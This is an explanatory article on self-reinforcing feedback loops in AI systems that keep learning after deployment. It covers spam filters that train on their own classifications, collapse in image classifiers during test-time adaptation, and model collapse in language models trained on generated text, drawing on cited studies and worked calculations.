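# Self-reinforcing feedback in AI systems that keep updating after deployment

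## How can a deployed AI system learn from its own judgments?

A self-updating AI system keeps learning after deployment from data that its own earlier behaviour helped to produce. A simple example is a mail filter that retrains on the messages it has filed as spam. The messages it files correctly give it current examples of spam, but any legitimate message it files by mistake is also labelled as spam, and later updates train on it as if the label were correct.

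Bogofilter, an open-source spam filter, can learn from its own classifications if the user switches on an option. The program counts how many spam messages and how many good messages have contained each word. It uses these counts to estimate how likely a message with that word is to be spam, then combines the estimates for all the words in a message into one score. With the option on, it also adds the message's words to the spam counts or the good counts, depending on how it classified the message. It leaves out only the messages it classifies as "unsure".

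Suppose that a new accountant, Ms Okafor, writes to someone who uses such a filter. Her name is not yet in the word list, so its spam estimate starts at a neutral 0.5. Her first message asks for urgent payment of an invoice. The filter files it as spam because of those words and records her name as having appeared in one spam message and no good ones. Bogofilter's method pulls the estimate for a rarely seen word towards the neutral value. If the neutral value has the same weight as one message, the estimate for her name is now 0.75. Her second message is milder, but her name raises its score enough for the filter to classify it as spam, and the estimate rises to 0.83. The third is a note about a meeting on Thursday, with nothing suspicious in it except her name. A strict filter classifies this as spam too, and the estimate rises to 0.875. The word list now shows that her name has appeared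 in three messages, all of them spam, but not that the filter supplied all three labels.

Bogofilter's manual urges caution with the option because errors persist and accumulate until somebody corrects them by hand. The documentation of *sa-learn*, the training tool of the open-source filter SpamAssassin, rules out training the learned classifier on its own verdicts, because experiments strongly indicated that this works badly. C-Command, however, has its filter SpamSieve train itself on the categories it predicts, and advises most users to leave the feature on. It expects users to correct the mistakes, so the results depend heavily on whether they check the spam folder.

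### Training, deployment and updating

During training, a program adjusts a model's weights, the numbers that determine how the model turns an input into an output, until the outputs fit a set of examples. Deployment is the stage when people use the trained model. A frozen model keeps the weights it had at release. A system built around a frozen model can still be self-updating if another part of the system changes, such as a file of notes that it reads before each task.

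Ground truth is the correct answer, established independently of the system being judged. For the accountant's mail, the ground truth is what the recipient would decide after reading it. A pseudo-label is a model's own prediction, used in training as if it were the correct answer, as all three "spam" labels on Ms Okafor's messages were.

Developers resort to pseudo-labels because correct labels cost money and arrive late, while the inputs keep changing. Spammers find new wording, and a camera system trained on clear days may have to work in fog. This difference between the training data and the data in use is called distribution shift. One response is test-time adaptation, which means updating a trained model on the unlabelled inputs it receives in use. Without labels, the update often has to depend on the model's own predictions, which the shift has made less reliable.

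*A Classification of Feedback Loops and Their Relation to Biases* (2023) counts retraining as a feedback loop only if the system's decisions affect which new examples enter the training set. A mail filter that retrains every week on a random sample of mail, labelled by a person who cannot see the filter's decisions, has memory but no feedback. A lender that retrains its model on repayment records does have a feedback loop, because only the people it chose to lend to have repayments to record.

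### Five routes back into the system

A system's output can return to it in several forms. They differ in what changes and in where independent information could get in.

| What returns | Example | What changes | Where an outside signal can enter |
|---|---|---|---|
| A label | An image classifier trains on its own predictions | The model's weights | People label some of the images |
| Training text | A language model's writing ends up in the text used to train its successor | The data pool, then the next model's weights | Fresh human writing, or checks that remove false text |
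| People's reactions | A traffic forecast sends drivers onto another road | The world, then the data recorded from it | Outcomes that the forecast could not have influenced |
| A reward the model gives itself | A language model answers a question many times and earns a reward for its most frequent answer | The model's weights | Answers that a computer or a person can check |
| Stored memory | An agent, a model that carries out tasks with software tools, saves a note and reads it next time | The notes, while the weights stay fixed | Test results, or a user who corrects the note |

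A system can learn from its own judgments through people's reactions, even when no one deliberately trains it on its own outputs. A content recommender may base its next recommendation partly on how long a user looked at an item the recommender had selected. *When Predictions Shape Reality* (2026), a survey of predictions that influence their own outcomes, describes a slower version in which decisions change the relative size of the groups that supply the next data. Later rounds sample less from a shrinking group, and in the extreme case the group disappears from the training data. Several routes can also operate at once. For example, a chatbot's mistaken answer may persuade a reader, who repeats it online, where it becomes training text for the next model.

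An update to a system built on a language model can change four parts of it: the weights, the memory, the scaffold and the tools. The memory consists of files or databases that the model consults. The scaffold is the surrounding program, which decides when to call the model and what to do with its output. Tools are programs the model can run, and some agents write their own. A faulty tool or a bad line in a standing instruction can alter later behaviour as much as retraining can.

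Some of these updates are much easier to undo than others. As the Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative's *When AI Systems Learn During Deployment, Our Safety Evaluations Break* points out, an operator can delete a harmful document from a database, but nobody knows how to reliably remove a harmful pattern from a model's weights. An operator who has kept an earlier copy of the weights can restore it, but the model then loses everything useful it has learned since.

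### Outside signal and feedback factor

The outside signal is the part of the training signal that does not depend on the model's own behaviour. For example, the mail filter SpamAssassin trains its learned classifier automatically by default, but ignores that classifier's score when choosing the training examples. A message counts as an example of spam only if the filter's other rules give it at least 12 points, including at least 3 from the header and 3 from the body. It counts as good mail only if it scores below 0.1. These rules can be wrong, but they do not change as the classifier learns.

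Stalwart's *Automatic learning*, a page from the documentation of a mail server, lists sources of evidence beyond the filter's own judgments. The server can learn spam from messages sent to trap addresses, which no legitimate sender would use, and from senders that appear on at least two independent blocklists. It is harder to prove that a message is good. If the filter classified a message as spam, but the sender is in the recipient's address book or the message continues a conversation in which the recipient had written, Stalwart adds it as an example of good mail. If Ms Okafor had been in the address book, her first message would have moved the count for her name toward good mail instead of spam.

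Some feedback that looks independent only repeats the system's own judgment. In *SURF*, Lockhart, Assefa and colleagues (2020) studied classifiers whose users can relabel mistakes. A user who does nothing may agree with the label or may just be busy. In their model, a busy user in effect returns the classifier's own label, so if a user is busy nine times out of ten, about 90 of every 100 mistakes come back as apparent confirmations. Their algorithm estimates how busy each user is from how often the user seems to accept labels that other evidence suggests are wrong, and then discounts that user's silence. In a simulation with images of handwritten digits, it recovered the correct labels better than standard methods for combining many workers' answers. The simulated users behaved just as the algorithm assumes, but real users may not.

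Whether an error fades or grows depends on the feedback factor, the number by which one round of updating multiplies a small deviation. Take a filter that marks 10 percentage points more mail as spam than it should. After three rounds the excess is:

10 × 0.8³ ≈ 5 points, 10 × 1³ = 10 points, or 10 × 1.2³ ≈ 17 points.

After ten rounds the figures are about 1, 10 and 62. A real filter's error could not keep multiplying for long, because the filter would run out of good mail to misfile, so the factor applies only to small deviations.

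The arithmetic also assumes that the filter is right when it has no deviation. A loop with a factor below 1 returns to its fixed point, the state that further updating leaves unchanged, even if that state is wrong. A stable loop can therefore be inaccurate. An outside signal can affect both stability and accuracy, because it can damp deviations and move the fixed point.

Engineers deliberately use feedback to stabilise machines, and *On the Societal Impact of Machine Learning* (2025) notes that a system with a feedback loop may behave better than the same system without one. Mathematical work on repeated retraining is less encouraging. *A Mathematical Model of the Hidden Feedback Loop Effect in Machine Learning* (2024) treats each round as a transformation of the data distribution and shows that, in the long run, the data either concentrate on a single value or thin out towards a density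 of zero. This theorem applies to an idealised loop, and a steady supply of independent data would change the problem.

### Ordinary error, forgetting and poisoning

In a self-reinforcing error, each mistake makes the next one more likely or more confident. A filter that doesn't update after deployment can misfile Ms Okafor's mail a hundred times, but this is ordinary error, because the filter's score for her name hasn't changed and the hundredth mistake rests on the same evidence as the first.

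Forgetting happens when an update on new data overwrites something a model used to do well. Feuerriegel (2026), in *Predictive maintenance in manufacturing*, studied this problem at Bosch, where models that predict maintenance needs had to handle 25 product configurations over five years. Learning a new configuration could worsen predictions for older ones that were still in production. Methods designed to preserve earlier learning reduced cost-related measures by more than 40 percent compared with the alternatives. These methods would not help the accountant, because a filter that preserved everything it had learned would also preserve what it had wrongly learned about her name.

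In data poisoning, someone outside the system deliberately plants false examples. Lockhart and colleagues mention users who relabel messages wrongly to protest against automation. The filter in the example, by contrast, went wrong without anyone intending harm. The two problems can combine, since an attacker who knows that a system trains on its own judgments may need to plant only the first mistake, which the system then reinforces.

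### How common self-updating is in late 2026

Small classifiers that update themselves are common. SpamAssassin's automatic learning is on by default, as are several of the sources that Stalwart's spam filter learns from. *Teaching AI to learn*, a January 2026 article in the AI publication Transformer, also counts social media algorithms as a rough example of systems that never stop learning, since they adjust to users' interests in real time.

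Most leading chat models, by contrast, keep fixed weights between releases. The firmest statement is in Anthropic's *Model IDs and versioning*, which covers models as recent as Claude Fable 5.2. It says that Anthropic does not update the weights of an existing model and releases any new version under a new name. The software around the model, including its safety classifiers, can still change and cause small differences in behaviour. Anthropic's statement applies only to Claude, and the evidence for other companies is more general. The publication Transformer described the weights of deployed frontier models as frozen, and Lawfare, which covers law and security, reported in early 2026 that developers had not yet made learning during use robust enough for large language models.

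Transformer gives two reasons for the caution. If every user's feedback changed the weights, malicious users could push a model towards racist output, and even well-meaning users would probably make it lose some of its original training. Sholto Douglas, a researcher at Anthropic, predicted that "continual learning", which means learning after the initial training, would be solved satisfactorily in 2026, but Anthropic's documentation still describes fixed weights.

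Exceptions include the coding company Cursor, which has updated a model from production use as often as every five hours. Updating through memory is far more common. Chatbots store facts about their users in a separate database, and coding agents read instruction files that they or their users have edited. A chatbot that saves a wrong conclusion in one conversation and relies on it in the next is a self-updating system, even though its weights have not changed.

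## What happens to image classifiers that adapt to their own predictions?

The feedback loop is easy to study in image classifiers because researchers can hide the correct labels while the model adapts, then use them to score every prediction. Most experiments use CIFAR-10, a set of small photographs in ten classes such as airplane and deer, or ImageNet, which has 1,000 classes. Two test sets, CIFAR-10-C and ImageNet-C, contain versions of these photographs with 15 kinds of damage, including noise, blur and fog, at five levels of severity. A classifier trained on clean photographs must adapt to the damaged ones without labels.

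### Two ways to update without labels

The update called Tent trains a model to be more confident. Wang, Shelhamer and colleagues (2020), in *Tent*, measured confidence by entropy. For each image, the classifier gives every class c a probability p_c, and the entropy of the prediction is

H = −Σ p_c log p_c.

Entropy is high when the probability is spread over many classes and zero when one class has all of it. With three classes, probabilities of 0.6, 0.3 and 0.1 have an entropy of 0.90, while 0.9, 0.07 and 0.03 have an entropy of 0.39. Tent pushes predictions from the first kind towards the second, whichever class has the highest probability. This is a form of sharpening, an update that moves probability towards the answers the model already rates as most likely.

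When a batch of images arrives, Tent recalculates the average and spread of the signals inside the network and rescales the signals accordingly, which undoes part of the shift. After the model makes its predictions, Tent averages their entropy over the batch and adjusts a small set of scaling parameters, less than 1% of the total, to lower that average. The adjustment takes effect from the next batch.

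The method relies on the observation that confident predictions are more often correct. *Tent* reported an error of 44.0% on ImageNet-C, against 49.9% for recalculating the signal statistics alone. It also reported that Tent raised the error from 71.3% to 79.8% when a model trained on handwritten digits had to read house numbers in street photographs. *The Entropy Enigma* (2024) later questioned the explanation for the method's successes. Its experiments left out images according to how confidently the model classified them, and the results suggested that confidence on individual images may matter less than people had thought.

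CoTTA, which Wang, Fink and colleagues (2022) introduced in *Continual Test-Time Domain Adaptation*, trains on pseudo-labels instead. It keeps two copies of the model, a teacher and a student, which start out identical. For each batch, the teacher's predicted probabilities serve as the pseudo-labels, and the student's weights change so that its predictions move closer to them. The teacher then takes a small step towards the student:

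new teacher = 0.999 × old teacher + 0.001 × student.

CoTTA's teacher is a running average of past students, so one bad batch barely changes it. CoTTA has two further safeguards. If the original model is unsure about an image, the teacher averages its predictions over several altered versions of that image. After each update, CoTTA resets a small random selection of the student's weights to their original values.

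### Why a constant answer scores perfectly

Suppose a classifier answers "deer" with probability 1 for every photograph. Each prediction has an entropy of zero, the lowest possible value, so Tent has no entropy left to reduce. On CIFAR-10, where the classes are equally common, 90% of the answers are wrong. A classifier that gave the correct answer with probability 1 every time would also have zero entropy, so minimizing entropy does not favor it over the one that always answers "deer".

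In the *Tent* paper, Wang and colleagues acknowledged that minimizing the entropy of a single prediction has this trivial solution, so they adjusted parameters that all the images in a batch share. This makes the constant answer harder to reach, but that answer still gives the lowest possible entropy. In *CAMA*, Kang and Guo (2026) proved that if every image in a batch has the same top class, the average probability of that class is at least e^(−H), where H is now the average entropy of the batch. At an average entropy of 0.5 the class has at least about 61% of the probability, and at 0.1 it has at least 90%. Lowering the entropy of such a batch further therefore moves the model towards the constant answer.

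A collapsed model gives one or a few answers whatever the input. In *Adapt in the Wild*, Niu, Chen and colleagues (2025) used Tent to adapt a model to severe noise and tracked the gradient, which sets the size and direction of each update. The gradient grew sharply as the collapse began, then shrank almost to zero. With almost no gradient, the model barely changes, so it has little chance of recovering by itself.

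### From a slight bias to one dominant class

Collapse can begin with a slight preference for some classes. Kang and Guo studied CLIP, a model that classifies an image by matching it to short descriptions, and found that its internal representations of different images become more similar when the images are damaged. On a measure that equals 1 when two representations point in the same direction, the average for pairs of images rose from 0.79 for clean photographs to 0.92 under heavy noise. If all the representations are similar, the model chooses the same few classes too often.

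Sharpening then turns these hesitant mistakes into confident ones. In a teacher–student method, the student learns from the mistakes as pseudo-labels, and its updates then shift the teacher towards them. The spam estimate for Ms Okafor's name rose in a similar way, but an image classifier shares its parameters across all classes, so a mistake about one image can change the predictions for many others.

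The spread of predicted classes narrows as a classifier keeps adapting to its own predictions. *Controlling Temporal Pseudo-Label Marginals for Stable Online Test-Time Adaptation* (Amar and Lindenbaum, 2026) measured this narrowing with an "effective number of classes", which equals 1,000 if a model predicts all the ImageNet classes equally often and 1 if it predicts only one. In the paper's tests, error tended to rise as this number fell. But the number can also fall because the camera is seeing fewer kinds of object.

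### A simulation with two classes

In *Persistent Test-time Adaptation in Recurring Testing Scenarios*, Hoang, Vo and Do (2023) reduced the problem to two overlapping bell curves. Class 0 is centred at 0 and class 1 at 2. Both have a standard deviation of 1, and they are equally common. The classifier starts with the true curves and labels about 84% of points correctly, the most the overlap allows. It then receives 6,000 points in batches of 10. For each batch, it gives every point the label of the curve that fits better, then moves each curve's centre 5% of the way towards the average of the points just given its label. It updates the widths in a similar way.

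The researchers added one fault. At every step they flipped 10% of the correct "class 1" labels to "class 0".

The flipped points lie mostly around 2, so they shift the class 0 curve towards class 1. The curve then fits more of the class 1 points, so the classifier labels them 0 without any flipping, which shifts the curve further. In the end the class 0 curve covered all the data, with its centre at 1, halfway between the true centres. The classifier labelled every point 0 and was right half the time. It stayed accurate in a control run without flipped labels.

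Hoang and colleagues also derived a condition for collapse. Let d be the distance from the centre of the class 0 curve to the true centre of class 1, which is 2 at the start. Let ε be the share of class 1 points among those labelled 0. In this example, collapse follows if, for long enough,

ε > 1 − d/2.

The threshold rises as the curve moves, from 10% when d is 1.8 to 25% when d is 1.5 and 50% when d is 1, where the two classes have merged. A constant error rate would end up below the threshold, but in this loop each shift of the curve produces more errors. The simulation renewed the fault at every step, so it shows that a persistent, one-sided fault can grow into collapse, but not that a single random slip would.

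The same pattern appeared with real photographs. Hoang and colleagues ran RoTTA, a teacher–student method, through the most heavily damaged versions of CIFAR-10 twenty times. Without adaptation, the model misclassified 43.5% of the images. RoTTA's error was 24.6% on the first pass, but it exceeded the unadapted model's on the seventh and reached 70.3% on the twentieth. As in the simulation, the predictions gradually concentrated in a few classes. By the last pass, RoTTA labelled almost every animal "deer" and labelled vehicles "airplane". Classes were most likely to merge if the original model already represented them as similar.

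A method that worked well on one set of images could fail on another. TRIBE, one such method, had an error rate of 18.0% on CIFAR-10-C on its twentieth pass, but 99.9% on ImageNet-C.

### Long streams and periodic resets

Tests before 2023 were often too short to show such a decline. In *RDumb*, Press, Schneider and colleagues (2023) built streams of 7.5 million ImageNet pictures, ten times as long as the usual test, in which one kind of image damage gradually gives way to another. They tested seven methods that learn from their own predictions. On the streams of medium difficulty, six of the seven had lower average accuracy than the same model without adaptation. The table gives the percentage of correct answers for some of the methods.

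| Method | Usual test | Long stream, medium difficulty |
|---|---|---|
| No adaptation | 18.0 | 17.3 |
| Recalculating signal statistics only | 31.5 | 27.9 |
| Tent | 15.6 | 1.4 |
| CoTTA | 34.0 | 7.7 |
| ETA (Tent's objective, applied only to selected images) | 43.8 | 1.1 |
| EATA (ETA with a penalty for moving away from the original weights) | 41.8 | 35.4 |
| RDumb (ETA with periodic resets) | 46.5 | 38.9 |

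The seventh method, EATA, scored 38.5% against the unadapted model's 42.0% when Press and colleagues switched to a different type of network, a vision transformer. They call a method "collapsed" if it does worse than no adaptation, even if it doesn't give the same answer for every image. Recalculating the signal statistics adapts the model to new images without training it on its own predictions. This method stayed above the unadapted model, so the damage came from self-training rather than from adaptation itself.

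RDumb returns the model to its original weights every 1,000 updates. Restoring some or all of a model's parameters in this way is called a reset. RDumb otherwise uses the same objective as ETA, so the resets account for the difference between 1.1% and 38.9%. Resets sacrifice little accuracy because ETA reached its best accuracy on a new kind of damage after about 200 updates, then declined more slowly than it had improved. The interval mattered little as long as it was not too short. In a separate tuning test, accuracy was 42.1% with resets every 125 updates, 46.7% with resets every 1,000, and 46.4% with resets every 2,000. *When and Where to Reset Matters for Long-Term Test-Time Adaptation* (Lim, Hwang and Lee, 2026) replaced the fixed schedule with resets that respond to the risk of collapse and affect only part of the model.

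### Is collapse still found in 2025 and 2026?

Researchers still find collapse in late 2026, though not in every test. Guha Majumdar and Saha (2026), in *When Test-Time Adaptation Helps, Harms, or Becomes Inactive*, found none when they ran Tent, EATA and statistics-only adaptation over 256 consecutive batches of CIFAR-10-C. In separate tests on 75 combinations of damage type and severity, Tent raised accuracy by 13.29 percentage points on average. It lowered accuracy in a few mild conditions, where the unadapted model was already at least 90% accurate. This is good evidence that Tent can help over a short period, but the 256-batch run was much shorter than the streams in *RDumb*, which lasted for more than 100,000 batches.

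The severity of the damage matters as well as length. In experiments by Niu and colleagues, Tent worked well at the middle noise level but gave every image the same class at the heaviest. Kang and Guo tested seven models that, like CLIP, match images to text, and Tent collapsed on six of them. In the CIFAR-10-C conditions where it collapsed, it put an average of 61% to 96% of the images into one class, depending on the model, although each class made up 10% of the data. An overall average can hide such a collapse. With the main CLIP model, Tent raised average accuracy over all kinds of damage from 61.2% to 62.0%, while accuracy on noisy images fell from 44.7% to 24.0%.

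Averaged teachers fail more slowly. In *Rethinking the Teacher-Student Framework for Test-Time Adaptation*, Sójka, Masana and colleagues (2026) note that the original weights gradually drop out of the average. With CoTTA's averaging factor of 0.999, their direct share in the teacher is 37% after 1,000 updates and less than 1% after 5,000. The later student weights that replace them carry the accumulated errors. They tested four teacher–student methods on long streams, and in 21 of 40 tests accuracy ended at least one percentage point below the unadapted model's. When they froze the teacher at its original weights, this happened in only three. A frozen teacher is an anchor, a fixed reference that limits how far the updating model can drift.

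The anchor also limits what the model can learn. In one of the long ImageNet-C tests, CoTTA reached 52.8% accuracy with its moving teacher and 35.4% with a frozen one. But with batches of 10 images instead of 64, accuracy was 3.8% with the moving teacher and 27.6% with the frozen one.

In November 2026, Amar and Lindenbaum tried to stop the narrowing directly by controlling the pseudo-label marginals, the share of pseudo-labels given to each class. Their method, SCALAR, keeps a window of recent predictions, usually 1,024. It scales down the classes that the model predicts too often and scales up those it predicts too rarely, until the totals roughly match a target, which is an equal share for every class unless the user sets another. The model then trains partly on these balanced predictions.

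In a version of ImageNet-C in which some classes were far more common than others, a fast-updating teacher–student model collapsed in two of three runs. With SCALAR it collapsed in none, and the average error fell from 86.8% to 48.1%. Under similar conditions, EATA without its usual penalty on drift collapsed in four of eight runs without SCALAR and in none with it. Tent collapsed in all three runs at 320 times its normal learning rate, which controls the size of each update, and in all three at 600 times. SCALAR prevented these collapses too. These were harsh tests, and Tent did not collapse at its normal learning rate.

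Balancing predictions across classes can prevent collapse without outside information, but it does not identify which classes are present, so equal shares can be the wrong target. When only 50 of the 1,000 classes appeared in the stream, a cautious version of EATA reached an error of 44.2% by its fifth pass. Adding SCALAR, which kept assigning probability to absent classes, raised the error to 48.7%. When Amar and Lindenbaum gave SCALAR the true class shares, the error was 42.6%.

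### Findings to test on other systems

1. A self-updating system can improve at first and later become worse than a frozen copy of itself. A fair test has to continue well past the early gains and keep the frozen copy for comparison.

2. If the updates reward confidence, rising confidence is not evidence of rising accuracy.

3. As errors reinforce one another, the outputs become less varied, and answers that the system already separates poorly merge first. A system that became steadily less accurate while its outputs stayed as varied as before would be failing in a different way.

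4. Averaging a model with its own recent versions delays drift but does not stop it. A reference that stays fixed gives firmer protection, at some cost to what the system can learn.

5. The same update rule can be stable in one setting and collapse in another. The size of the shift, the speed of updating and the mix of incoming data all affect the outcome.

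## What happens to language models trained on text that models wrote?

Language models learn largely from web text, and earlier models wrote a growing share of that text. This feedback loop is slower than the one in an image classifier that updates on every batch, because it completes a cycle only when a developer trains a new model. Researchers simulate the loop by training a model, having it write a dataset, training the next model on that dataset, and repeating these steps, with each round called a generation. The loss of diversity and accuracy that can follow is usually called "model collapse".

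### Nine generations of a small model

The best-known experiment, reported in *AI models collapse when trained on recursively generated data* (Shumailov, Shumaylov and colleagues, 2024), used OPT-125m, a small language model from Meta with 125 million parameters. The researchers trained it further on wikitext2, a collection of Wikipedia articles. They then split the articles into blocks of 64 tokens (words or pieces of words) and had the model write the next 64 tokens for each block. They trained the next model on these continuations and repeated the process up to the ninth generation.

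Each model's perplexity was measured on real articles it had not seen. A perplexity of 34 means that the model is as uncertain about the next token, on average, as if it faced 34 equally likely options. Training on real articles lowered the perplexity from 115 to 34. In later generations trained only on generated text, it rose by 20 to 28 points. The rise was minor when each generation's training data included a random 10% of the original articles. Those models also made ten passes over their data instead of five, so the retained articles may not explain the whole difference.

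Later generations produced more of the text to which the first model would have assigned a high probability, and also some sequences that it would never have produced. Given a passage about medieval church towers, the first model continued with muddled but relevant remarks on church architecture, the fifth listed languages, and the ninth listed jackrabbits with tails of various colours. To check whether such repetition was the cause of the decline, Shumailov and colleagues penalised repeated phrases, but this doubled the perplexity.

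"AI models collapse when trained on recursively generated data" distinguishes early model collapse, in which a model loses information about rare cases, from late model collapse, in which its output bears little resemblance to the original data and often varies much less. The paper's experiment does not isolate the cause of this narrowing, because the models generated text with beam search, which looks for likely continuations instead of sampling at random and could itself narrow the output. The paper's mathematical analysis shows that random sampling would be enough to cause the narrowing.

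### How sampling loses rare cases

Suppose that one sentence in 10,000 contains a certain dialect word, and that a model has learned this frequency perfectly. It writes 10,000 sentences for its successor. The expected number with the word is one, so the model has no bias against it. But the probability that none of the sentences contains it is

(1 − 1/10,000)^10,000 ≈ 37%.

If a word is missing from the text a model generates, a successor that copies the frequencies in that text gives the word a probability of zero, and no later generation can recover it. A real neural network gives every word at least a tiny probability, so the word is not completely lost, but the successor still has no evidence of how often people use it.

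The same thing happens to a continuous quantity. Take a bell curve, or Gaussian, with a certain mean and variance (the average squared distance from the mean). Draw n numbers from it, fit a new bell curve to them, draw n numbers from the new curve, and so on. The maximum-likelihood estimate, which is the curve that makes the sample most probable, uses the sample's own mean and the average squared distance from that mean. Since the sample mean lies closer to the sampled points than the true mean does, this estimate is slightly too small on average:

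expected new variance = (1 − 1/n) × old variance.

With n = 100, each generation keeps 99% of the expected variance, so half of it is gone after about 69 generations (0.99^69 ≈ 0.50). With n = 10,000, the same loss takes about 6,900 generations. Rare cases disappear much faster than the variance does. In the original curve, about 1 number in 370 lies more than three standard deviations from the mean. Once the variance has halved, only about 1 in 45,000 lies that far out, if the mean has not moved.

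Dividing by n − 1 instead of n when estimating the variance keeps its expected value constant across generations. Shumailov and colleagues proved that the variance still shrinks to zero with probability 1, because each generation multiplies it by a random factor. A rise of 50% followed by a fall of 50% leaves 75% of the starting value, although the two factors, 1.5 and 0.5, average 1. A few runs with a very large variance keep the average up while nearly all the others shrink. Without the correction, the variance also falls faster in a typical run than on average. At n = 100, it halves in about 34 generations in a typical run, while the average takes 69. *A Probabilistic Perspective on Model Collapse* (2025) argues that the single run is what matters in practice, because developers can't afford to train many lineages of a large model and average them.

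The mean drifts too. If one generation's mean is 0.1 too high, the next generation's will also be 0.1 too high on average, so the feedback factor for an error in the mean is exactly 1. The loop neither magnifies nor corrects the error, and each generation adds a new random one.

### Chance and a fixed push

Sharpening in a classifier differs from random sampling because it consistently favours the answer that starts out more likely. Suppose a model gives answer A a probability of 60% and answer B 40%. Sharpening moves probability towards A in every run. If each generation instead copies a random sample of the previous one's answers, A's expected share stays at 60%, but chance moves its actual share up or down until one answer has disappeared. Over many runs, A survives in 60% and B in 40%.

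*Break Step* (Liu and Han, 2026) used an accident in some widely used software to compare the two processes in real language models. A language model uses random numbers to pick each token, and a computer generates those numbers from a starting number called a seed. In vLLM, a program for running language models, a user who sets one seed for a whole batch of prompts gives every prompt the same random numbers. These numbers then favor the same tokens at the same position in thousands of unrelated texts. Training on those texts makes the favored tokens more probable. If the next generation uses the same seed, the random numbers favor those tokens again, and the tokens are chosen by a wider margin.

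Liu and Han trained StableLM-2-1.6B, a model with 1.6 billion parameters, for three generations, each on 2,100 of its own texts. They measured variety as the share of four-word sequences that were unique. When every text in every generation used the same seed, this share fell from 0.98 to 0.15, and one phrase appeared in every text. When each text had its own seed, the share stayed at 0.999. When all texts in a generation used the same seed but the seed changed between generations, the share stayed at about 0.95, so the rapid loss of variety required the same bias across many texts and across generations.

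Without the repeated seed, five of the eight models tested drifted slowly. After three generations, the perplexity of their text, as measured by another model, was between a third higher and about twice as high as at the start. The other three models became incoherent. In one of these, Granite-3.3-2B, 93% of samples contained long runs of symbols, yet almost every four-word sequence was still unique. Image classifiers lost variety as they lost accuracy, but a language model can apparently fail without becoming repetitive, and a measure of variety would not detect that failure.

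The finding casts some doubt on earlier reports of very fast collapse. Liu and Han examined the data from one published experiment and found that three quarters of the texts in one round each appeared 54 to 60 times, which is the pattern a shared seed would produce. They did not establish how much this affected the experiment's results, and they did not check other experiments.

### Replacing old data or adding to it

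In all these loops, each generation's text replaces the text before it. Gerstgrasser, Schaeffer and colleagues (2024), in *Is Model Collapse Inevitable?*, asked what happens if it is added to the original data instead. They tested this in experiments and explained the results with a linear model, which predicts a number as a weighted sum of d inputs. The first model fits T real examples whose labels contain random noise with variance σ². Each later model fits labels that the previous model produced, with new noise added. The first model's expected error is

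E = σ²d / (T − d − 1).

If each dataset replaces the last, the error after n generations is n × E, because every generation adds its own noise to the errors it inherits. If the datasets accumulate, the noise from generation i affects only one part in i of the data when it arrives. Its contribution to the squared error therefore shrinks to 1/i², and the total is

E × (1 + 1/4 + 1/9 + … + 1/n²),

which never exceeds E × π²/6, or about 1.64 × E. They also considered datasets that grow at the same rate but contain only the latest model's output. The error then rises slowly, without a limit.

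| Error as a multiple of the first model's | After 10 generations | After 100 generations |
|---|---|---|
| New data replace old data | 10 | 100 |
| New data replace old data, but the dataset grows | 2.9 | 5.2 |
| New data accumulate with old data | 1.55 | 1.63 |

The bound depends on each generation's noise being independent. If every generation added the same error in the same direction, the total error would grow without limit, as 1 + 1/2 + 1/3 and so on. Accumulation therefore protects against random error far better than against consistent bias.

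Gerstgrasser and colleagues trained small language models of 9 to 126 million parameters on TinyStories, a collection of simple children's stories, starting from scratch in every generation. The smallest model's loss, which is the logarithm of its perplexity, started at 1.82. When new synthetic data replaced the earlier data, the loss rose to 2.39 in the fourth generation and 2.91 in the tenth, so perplexity tripled from about 6 to 18. When the data accumulated instead, the loss fell slightly, to 1.74 in the fourth generation. A purely synthetic dataset of the same size as the accumulated one gave 2.18, so size alone does not explain the difference. Sampling that strongly favoured likely tokens raised the loss under replacement to 9.85 by the tenth generation, but barely affected it under accumulation.

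These results are good evidence that keeping old data helps, but they have limits. The accumulating models ran for only about five generations. GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 wrote the "real" stories, so the experiment tested whether models stay close to a fixed first dataset, not to human writing. In a parallel experiment with photographs of faces, accumulation slowed the rise in error but did not stop it, and details such as glasses largely disappeared from the generated faces.

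Accumulating synthetic data also adds no knowledge. *Recursive Learning Without Collapse* (He, Xu and Cheng, 2025) points out that synthetic data derived entirely from one batch of real data can't contain more information than that batch did. Only fresh real data can add information, and how much a training loop needs depends on how the developer weights real data against synthetic data.

### The dispute over the term

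Researchers can disagree about whether the same graph shows model collapse. Alemohammad and colleagues ran an experiment with generated faces in which the error doubled by the fifth generation and then levelled off. They counted this as collapse because the error had risen, while Gerstgrasser and colleagues considered collapse avoided because the error had stopped rising.

Schaeffer, Kazdan and colleagues (2025), in *Position*, found eight definitions of model collapse in 28 papers. Some count any rise in average error as collapse, while others require a catastrophic rise or one without limit. Others define collapse as rare cases vanishing from the model's output, distinct categories merging or false content appearing. One concerns how much additional training data helps. These definitions can be confused even within a single theorem. Shumailov and colleagues proved that when a bell curve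 is repeatedly refitted to its own samples, its expected distance from the original grows without limit while its variance shrinks to zero. Schaeffer and colleagues show that the distance grows entirely because the mean wanders, and would grow even if no rare cases were lost.

Schaeffer, who also worked on the accumulation experiments, and his colleagues argue that the alarming predictions rest on an unrealistic scenario. Developers don't discard the internet's existing text after training a model, and the leading ones already hold large collections of human text. In the simplest sampling model, total collapse is also slow. The expected number of generations before only one outcome remains is proportional to the size of the dataset multiplied by its entropy, a measure of the variety in the data. With about a quadrillion tokens of public text, developers could train trillions of models before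 noticing the start of total collapse.

That estimate is of little use for rare cases, which can vanish in the first generation, as the dialect word did. Schaeffer and colleagues accept this and expect some rare content to be lost, as do Shumailov and colleagues, who stress that rare cases often concern marginalised groups. Schaeffer and colleagues say that nobody knows how much will be lost or how quickly. Deletion of the original data is also more plausible for a product that learns from its users than for a model trained on the web. He and colleagues note that California's privacy law can limit how long a company keeps personal data, so the original data may not be available for the next round of training.

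The strongest argument on the other side is that mixing in real data does not remove the harm. Dohmatob, Feng and colleagues (2024), in *Strong Model Collapse*, studied a linear model trained on both kinds of data, in which the synthetic data follow a slightly wrong rule. With abundant data, the extra error is approximately

(synthetic share)² × (mismatch between the wrong rule and the right one).

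This term does not shrink as the dataset grows, which threatens the usual practice of improving models by training them on more data. It is also why the paper can report collapse, meaning error that stays above some minimum, with as little as 1% synthetic data. But at 1% the extra error is only one ten-thousandth of the mismatch, which matters only for a model that is already very accurate. When half the data are synthetic, the extra error is a quarter of the mismatch. The argument is stronger when synthetic data make up a large share of the dataset and all contain the same mistake.

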